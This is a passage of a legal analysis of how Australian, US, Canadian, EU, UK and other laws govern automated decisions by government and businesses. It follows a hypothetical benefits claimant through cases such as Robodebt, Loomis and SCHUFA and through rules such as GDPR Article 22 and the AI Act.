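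The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It said the government should explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also said debt collectors should treat people with dignity, consider their circumstances first, and normally stop collecting while someone disputes a debt. None of the recommendations required a human to make every decision. Pausing collection during a dispute would have helped most victims more than having an official sign the first letter.

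The inquiry also published thousands of documents that lawyers in the class action had not seen. Two victims used them to argue that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. This is misfeasance in public office if the officials also knew of, or disregarded, the likely harm. The government settled before trial. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach approved up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. People whose money the government took can choose a fixed A$1,750 or have their losses assessed individually. All individually assessed compensation should be paid by July 2028.

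Under the settlement, people can receive compensation even if officials later recalculated their debt properly and found that they owed as much as the government had taken, or more. They qualify if the original demand caused them financial loss or certain kinds of harm. A settlement is a compromise and sets no precedent, but the terms of this one imply that an accusation without proper evidence can wrong even people who did owe money.

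Parliament passed a law in September 2026 on how the tax and benefit systems should treat these payments. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that about 125,000 people would pay no tax on them and that income tests would not count them. Without such a law, compensation for false debts might have reduced some people's benefits.

Wider reform is slower. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies that they use computer programs for decisions that significantly affect people. In July the federal government began work on regulating automated decisions, led by the Attorney-General, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency)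 Bill 2026* (2026), would generally stop federal agencies from automating discretionary judgements. That would go further than the royal commission did, but it would not have stopped Robodebt by itself, because officials could have presented averaging as a calculation involving no discretion.

### Goldberg, Mathews and the missing value

American courts start from the constitutional guarantee of due process. New York had let officials stop welfare payments after a written exchange and hold a full hearing only afterwards. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that the hearing must come first, because someone who qualified for help might otherwise have nothing to live on while she waited. The Court required that recipients know the reasons, be able to speak in person and question witnesses, and have an impartial decision-maker who explains the result. It observed that many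 recipients could not write well enough to defend themselves on paper. It also described a national commitment to the "dignity and well-being" of everyone in the country. The ruling aimed both to prevent errors and to protect dignity, and it fits Maria's situation closely.

Six years later the Court became more cautious. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefit after officials reviewed his file, without a hearing beforehand. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court told judges to weigh three factors:

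1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of it, and how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguards.

Eldridge lost, mainly because the Court thought that doctors' reports were reliable and that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on poverty. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed.

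The test resembles a calculation, though judges do not use numbers. Hearings are worth holding if the number of errors they prevent, multiplied by the harm each error would do, exceeds their cost. Of every hundred people with Maria's score, thirty are honest. Suppose that hearing all hundred would clear twenty of the honest people, that each wrongful stop does $3,000 of harm, and that each hearing costs $200. The city would spend $20,000 to prevent $60,000 of harm, so the test favours hearings. But if the city had already checked bank statements, so that only one person in the hundred was honest, hearings would still cost $20,000 and could prevent at most $3,000 of harm. The test would then allow the city to accuse all hundred of fraud without hearing any of them.

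Mashaw criticised this test in 1976 because it left out values such as dignity and equality. Judges can count dignity as part of the private interest, but the test weighs that interest by the risk of losing it through an error. Where errors are very unlikely, even a strong interest in dignity counts for almost nothing. Dignity would have to be a separate factor, as it was for Lord Reed.

### Technological due process

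The American legal scholar Danielle Citron applied this law to software in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Under American law, people can claim a hearing when officials decide their individual cases. They have no constitutional right to one when officials make a general rule, but agencies usually have to publish a draft of the rule and consider comments. Citron argued that software mixes rulemaking with individual decisions, often without the safeguards for either. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system without a vote or public comment, and the system then applied them to individual families.

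She proposed that agencies test their systems, let the public comment on policies embedded in code, and keep an audit trail that shows which rules and facts produced each decision. She also wanted hearing officers to learn about automation bias and explain in writing how much they relied on a computer, and she wanted agencies to avoid automating decisions that call for discretion.

Citron saw a further problem in the *Mathews* test. Hiring an expert to examine a program's code may cost far more than one claimant's benefit is worth, so a judge who considers only that claimant will refuse to pay for the expert. But if the expert finds a faulty rule, the finding can help everyone to whom the program applied it. Citron therefore wanted judges to count those people too. Her argument strengthens the case for letting claimants have a program examined, and it does not rely on dignity. However, it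 does not help someone whose case went wrong for a reason that nobody else shares.

### A sentence and a teacher's score

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also linked him to a shooting, which he denied. The COMPAS program rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check how a secret program had reached its score. He also claimed a right to an individual sentence instead of one based on a group, and objected that the program took his sex into account.

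In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence imposed with the help of COMPAS risk scores. According to Sales, the court relied heavily on the fact that a human judge had made the decision and that Loomis could "review and challenge" the scores before that judge. It also required reports to carry written warnings, for example that COMPAS relies on data about groups and that some studies suggest it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. The court thought a human in the loop was an adequate answer to the objections about secrecy, error and the lack of individual treatment. This is doubtful, because a judge who has read the warnings still does not know whether a particular score is wrong.

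Teachers in Houston had more success with a similar complaint. Their school district paid a company to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and used the scores when deciding whom to dismiss. The company kept its method secret, even from the district. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He noted that mistakes could come from bad data or faulty code, and that correcting one teacher's score could change everyone else's. He held that the company could keep its method secret, but that the district might then have to stop dismissing teachers over scores that nobody could verify. The district settled and agreed not to use such scores for dismissals.

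The teachers' due process claim rested on secrecy, which mattered because it could hide errors. The same judge rejected their broader claim that the system was too irrational to be constitutional. If the district had published the method and data, the due process claim would have been much weaker, although teachers would still have lost their jobs because of a score. The score also had less weight in Loomis, where the judge could consider other facts, than in the teachers' case, where the district had made the scores themselves a reason for dismissal.

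### American rules since 2024

In 2024 a federal judge found that Tennessee's system for deciding who qualifies for public health insurance had denied people due process, partly because it used wrong or incomplete data and partly because people did not get fair hearings. The ruling follows *Goldberg* but rests mainly on the system's errors.

A points system can raise the same issue without any software. In 2025 the United States government used a law of 1798 to deport Venezuelans whom it accused of belonging to a gang. Officers used a form on which eight points were enough to identify someone as a member, and certain tattoos counted for four. The Supreme Court held in May that about 24 hours' notice, with no information on how to contest removal, was inadequate. It did not rule on the form, but it insisted that people must have a real chance to challenge officials' conclusions about them,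 because it was concerned about errors that nobody could reverse after a deportation.

Due process does not bind private employers or lenders, so states have begun to write separate rules for them. In 2025, California adopted regulations for businesses that let technology replace human judgement in major decisions about jobs, loans or housing. From January 2027, these businesses must tell people that they do this and explain the result on request. They must usually also let people opt out or appeal to a human. A human counts as making the decision only if she understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. The official with 400 files a day would fail that test. The regulations do not cover government agencies, including any Californian equivalent of Maria's housing office.

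### Canada's levels of impact

In *Baker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that officials owe people more procedural fairness when more is at stake for them, though this is only one of the factors that determine how much is owed. In *Vavilov* (2019), it added that where reasons are required, officials must both reach a defensible result and justify it to the people concerned. That comes close to the dignity argument, since it concerns what people are owed as well as whether the result was right.

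Canada's best-known case on risk scores was decided on a narrower ground. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, objected that the prison service used psychological tests on Indigenous prisoners without checking that the tests worked for them. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the service had breached its statutory duty to take reasonable steps to keep its information accurate, because it had ignored doubts about the tests for years instead of checking for errors. The judges did not find that the tests gave wrong results, and they rejected Ewert's constitutional claims.

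Since 2020, federal departments have also had to follow the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government revised in 2025. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels according to its likely impact, including on people's dignity and autonomy. At all but the lowest level, the department must tell people in advance that it will use a system to help make the decision, and must explain any refusal. At the two highest levels, where harm is serious and hard to reverse, a human must make the final decision.

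This is the clearest attempt in any of these countries to reserve grave cases for human decision-makers, and it includes dignity among the reasons. Its weakness is that the department assesses its own system. If Maria's benefit came from a federal department, officials could argue that a stopped payment is only a moderate, reversible harm, and so let the program decide. She could answer that nobody can reverse an eviction, and that the questionnaire leaves out what it means to be accused of fraud. The directive is also an internal policy that does not apply to provinces or cities.

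Quebec has gone further by statute. Since September 2023, public bodies and companies there must tell people when a decision rests exclusively on automated processing. On request, they must give the reasons and main factors, and let the person present their case to an employee who can review the decision. This hearing comes after the decision, so it may still be too late for someone who needed the money to pay rent.

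Canadian courts have been reluctant to examine whether software, rather than the named official, made a decision. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an applicant for a work permit complained that immigration software had in effect refused him. The Federal Court answered that a visa officer had made the decision, and that it would review whether the decision was reasonable in the same way whether or not artificial intelligence had been involved. If the officer had merely accepted the software's output, the decision would have been human in name only. To show this, the applicant would need evidence of how long the officer spent on the file and what else the officer read, which applicants rarely have.

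## The European right not to be subject to an automated decision

Under European Union law, it would have mattered whether the officer or the software had refused the work permit. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation also requires organisations to be able to show that they process data lawfully, so someone who suspects that software made the decision has less to prove than the applicant in Canada did.

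### The clause and its exceptions

Article 22 applies only if three conditions hold. The first is that there is a decision. The GDPR does not define "decision", but one of its recitals (the explanatory statements before the articles) gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

The second condition is that the decision rests solely on automated processing. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after accusing them of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the accusations, but the court found their role little more than symbolic and treated the closures as automated decisions. On that reasoning, Maria's city could not avoid Article 22 by hiring an official to confirm 400 stops a day.

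The third condition concerns the effect on the person. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect because it ends a payment the person may be entitled to. Refusing a loan or a job usually has no legal effect, since the applicant was not entitled to it, but the refusal can affect a person just as much.

If Maria's city were in the EU, her case would meet all three conditions, and the city would need one of three exceptions. It could not use the exception for decisions necessary for a contract, because her benefit does not depend on a contract. It could hardly rely on her explicit consent, because someone who needs the money for rent is not free to refuse. That leaves the exception for decisions authorised by an EU or national law that also protects the person's rights. The recital mentions laws for monitoring fraud and tax evasion, so a parliament could authorise a program like the one that stopped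 Maria's benefit.

When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent to justify an automated decision, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Police and prosecutors follow a separate directive with a similar rule.

Governments had to write Article 15 of the 1995 directive, the predecessor of Article 22, into their own national laws. The two differ in several ways:

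| | Article 15 (1995) | Article 22 (GDPR) |
|---|---|---|
| Processing covered | Only processing meant to evaluate a person, such as their conduct or creditworthiness | Any automated processing, including profiling |
| Contracts | Allowed if the person got what they asked for, or had safeguards such as a chance to give their view | Allowed if necessary for the contract, and always with safeguards |
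| Consent | No exception | Explicit consent is enough, with safeguards |
| Human intervention | Not mentioned | The person can demand it |
| Sensitive data, such as health | No special limit | Only with explicit consent, or under a law that serves a substantial public interest |

The change to the contract exception helps people like Bygrave's bank customer, who was pleased with a loan offer only because he did not know the program had ignored facts in his favour. Under the 1995 rule, the bank could have argued that it owed him no safeguards because he had got his loan. The consent exception, by contrast, lets people give up a protection that they could not give up before.

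### When a score is a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which tells national courts how to interpret EU law, first ruled on Article 22 in a case about a woman known as OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. To predict whether someone will repay, SCHUFA assigns them to a group of people with similar characteristics. When OQ asked for her data, SCHUFA gave her her score and a rough outline of the method. It refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets, and said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

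The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know the factors behind it.

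The CJEU also described Article 22 as a "prohibition in principle". Until then, some lawyers had read the "right not to be subject" to such decisions as a right that people had to claim. On the CJEU's reading, an organisation that makes a prohibited decision breaks the law even if nobody complains. This matters for people who never learn that a program decided their case.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, it was not obvious that a score was a decision, and the CJEU relied on the German court's account of how lenders used it. A bank that could show its staff often lend to people with low scores might therefore get a different result. The ruling also concerned two separate companies, whereas Maria's office both produces the score and acts on it. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court soon applied the reasoning within a single public body, in a case about a program that estimated jobseekers'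 chances of finding work. Employment counsellors were supposed to have the final say, but in December 2023 the court held that the program's estimate could still be an automated decision if it largely determined what they did, and it told a lower court to find out whether it did.

How often officials agree with a program is not enough to answer that question, because careful officials will usually agree with a program that is usually right. A better test is whether they catch its mistakes. About 30 of every 100 claimants with Maria's score of 0.70 are honest, so an official who investigates each case properly should restore many of their payments. An official who restores only two is either following the score or failing to find the other 28 honest people. Either way, the score in effect determines the decision.

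### What counts as an explanation

In the second case, an Austrian phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency later told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

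An Austrian court had already ruled that CK was entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved, a right that the GDPR attaches to automated decisions. The dispute was about what the agency had to disclose. An expert appointed by another court recommended giving CK the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also recommended a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

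In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not use either. The complexity of a system does not excuse an organisation from explaining it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the applicant, CK, how far different data would have changed the result.

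If an agency thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian law that generally let companies refuse access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. CK may still be unable to check the explanation herself, but an independent authority or court can check it for her. Eric Loomis was worse off in Wisconsin, because the judge who heard his challenge to a secret score could not see how it worked either.

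The CJEU said the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it. Suppose Maria's office writes that she would have scored 0.55 if she had moved once instead of twice. She now knows that she lost the benefit because of her moves, and she can send proof that her landlord sold the building. But the letter does not explain why moving should count as evidence of fraud. In Vredenburgh's terms, it gives a causal explanation without the normative one that people usually need to contest a decision.

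The words "actually applied" matter for language models because a court could reasonably reject a persuasive letter whose reasons are not the ones that produced the result. The office would do better to rerun the model with one fact changed and tell Maria how the result differs.

National authorities have begun to enforce these duties. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000. The company had automatically rejected credit card applications from people with good credit, and had not properly explained the rejections when the applicants asked.

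### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 22 and the right to this explanation apply only if no human really took part in the decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers some of the remaining cases. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits, and systems for credit scoring, recruitment and assisting judges.

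Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system to give this work to people with enough competence, training, authority and support. Reviewers working under these conditions would have a much better job than the one that allows 72 seconds for each file.

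But they do not generally require a human to judge each case. A city could comply by having a trained supervisor watch the program and intervene when something looks wrong, while the program goes on stopping individual payments. The Act requires separate confirmation of each result only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, and two people must usually confirm those matches.

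Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made using the output of a high-risk system. The right covers most of the listed systems and applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the right in the GDPR, this right also applies when a human made the decision with the system's help. If the screening program had been one of the listed systems, Carmen Arroyo could have used such a right against the building manager who turned her son away without knowing why.

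The AI Act excludes simple programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so it would probably not cover Robodebt's averaging of yearly income. Article 22 has no such limit, which is one reason to keep both laws.

The duties for high-risk systems were supposed to apply from August 2026. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council of the EU, where national governments vote, approved an amendment that postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems like Maria's, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. It is less clear when people can use the right to an explanation, because that right is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed duties but depends on the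 list of high-risk systems.

### The proposal to reword Article 22

A separate bill, not yet law, would change Article 22 itself. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the right "not to be subject" to automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make such decisions only under the existing exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also saw it as a move away from a general ban.

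The new wording alone might have changed little, because a decision outside the exceptions would still be illegal. A second, more important change would let organisations rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. At present, a bank with forty loan officers will struggle to show that it needs a program to decide alone. Under the proposal, having those officers would no longer count against it. Most automated decisions by lenders and insurers concern contracts, so this could make full automation normal in those fields, although customers could still ask for a human to intervene afterwards.

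The governments' first compromise, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), appeared in February. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the text for dropping both changes to Article 22. Three months later, a revised draft, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the familiar "right not to be subject" but restored the looser contract exception. It added that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive.

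The governments announced their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The governments and Parliament can start negotiating only after that, so the wording may change again (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). A looser contract exception would make little difference to Maria, since she has no contract with the city.

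### The United Kingdom's reform

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, has since replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by automated means. They no longer need a contract, consent or a special law, though they still need one of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. Stricter conditions apply if the decision rests even partly on sensitive data, such as health records.

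Britain's safeguards resemble the EU's. Organisations must tell people about such decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. The main difference is that an organisation in the EU has to justify automating a decision before it starts, while in Britain a person who objects usually has to act after the decision is made. People who are frightened, ill or unsure of their English are the least likely to object.

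The British law improves on the GDPR in one respect by explaining what "solely" means. A decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the result. Merely confirming scores would probably not count as meaningful involvement. But the law does not say how much time or information an official needs to review a decision meaningfully, and it lets ministers make regulations about which cases qualify. A government that wanted to automate a service could use this power to approve a weak form of review.

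If a human was meaningfully involved in a decision, Article 22 does not apply, but the other data protection rules do. In *What if Article 22 doesn’t apply to our processing?*, the ICO, the British regulator, says organisations must still follow the general principles and have a lawful ground for profiling people.

### Courts, treaties and a possible new human right

French law remains stricter for courts than Article 22. Under the current version of the 1978 rule, a court decision that assesses someone's behaviour may not be based on automated processing that evaluates aspects of their personality. A judge who based a sentence on a risk score would break this rule even if she had considered the case carefully herself. The rule protects defendants from being judged on a profile, but it could also deprive a judge of evidence that someone she is about to jail is unlikely to reoffend.

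France is more permissive towards its administration, which may automate individual decisions if it can explain to people in detail how the program treated their case. In 2018 its Constitutional Council added that officials may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval. This requirement helps keep officials responsible for decisions, since they can defend a rule only if they know what it is. Authorities also may not let a program alone decide an administrative appeal, so a human must be involved when someone contests an automated decision this way.

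Under Italy's 2025 AI law, only judges may decide what the law means and how to assess the facts and evidence. In public administration, AI may only support officials, and the person who makes the decision remains solely responsible for it. This comes closer than Article 22 to requiring someone to answer for an accusation. But making one person "solely responsible" could also turn an overworked official into a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for the program's errors while the people who bought and designed it avoid blame.

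Outside the EU, the broadest effort is Convention 108+, the 2018 revision of a data protection treaty by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries. In 2025 it still lacked the 38 ratifications it needs to take effect. It gives people a right not to face a significant, solely automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration", unless a law authorises the decision and protects them. The official commentary says that people should be able to object that a profile does not fit their situation, and that human dignity requires safeguards so that people are not treated as mere objects. Maria could use this wording to demand that the office consider her letter before it acts. The treaty does not require a human to consider it, so a city might argue that a language model could.

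China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect their rights, and refuse decisions made solely by automated means. As in Britain, the person has to object, so they must know that a program made the decision.

The Israeli legal scholar Yuval Shany, a former chair of the United Nations Human Rights Committee, argued in 2023 that a new human right to a human decision is emerging. Countries with very different governments have adopted similar rules within a few years, which gives his argument some support. Such a right would also protect people more strongly than data protection law does, because states could not set it aside simply to save money.

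But the laws agree less than they seem to. Brazil's data protection law originally required a natural person to review automated decisions on request. That requirement was removed before the law took effect, and when Congress tried to restore it in 2019, the president vetoed it. Brazilians can still ask for a review, but another program may carry it out. Britain has since made it easier to automate decisions, and EU governments have considered doing so for contracts. Almost every country also lets its parliament authorise exceptions. The laws agree most closely that people should be able to learn about an important automated decision and challenge it. Shany's claim is therefore stronger as a proposal for what international law should recognise than as a description of what states already accept.

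### Where the rules leave Maria

Suppose Maria's country passes a law authorising automatic stops for suspected fraud and letting claimants ask for a human review. According to the CJEU, such a law must at least give people the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and challenge the decision. It must also require measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. Maria would then have a real opportunity to take part, because she could learn that her moves had raised her score, explain them, and have an official reconsider the case.

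However, Article 22 does not explicitly require the official to do this before the payment stops. Maria would have a good case that a safeguard is not "suitable" if it arrives after her eviction. But the city could reply that the GDPR gives people a right to contest a decision, which they can do only after it has been made.

It is also doubtful how far the article protects dignity. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, says the article is closely connected with human dignity and protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. But if every important automated decision treated people as objects, it would be odd to allow such decisions whenever a contract requires them. The exceptions make more sense if the article protects an interest in taking part in the decision, which people can weigh against benefits such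 as a quicker loan.

The article can also cover both decisions that condemn people, such as a fraud accusation, and decisions that do not, such as refusing a loan, with the same safeguards for each. A single rule for both is likely to be too weak to protect someone accused of fraud or too strict for a lender.

The GDPR does least for human responsibility. It holds the organisation that controls the data responsible, so an authority can order the city to stop or a court can award Maria compensation. But no official has to believe that she cheated before the city treats her as a cheat, or afterwards unless she asks for a review.

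The EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which covers people who find work through apps, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or end a worker's account. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive reserves a few serious decisions for humans, much as Adams-Prassl and his colleagues proposed for dismissals, and lets companies automate many others. A driver whom Uber suspects of fraud will therefore have a clearer right to a human decision than a tenant whom a city suspects of fraud.
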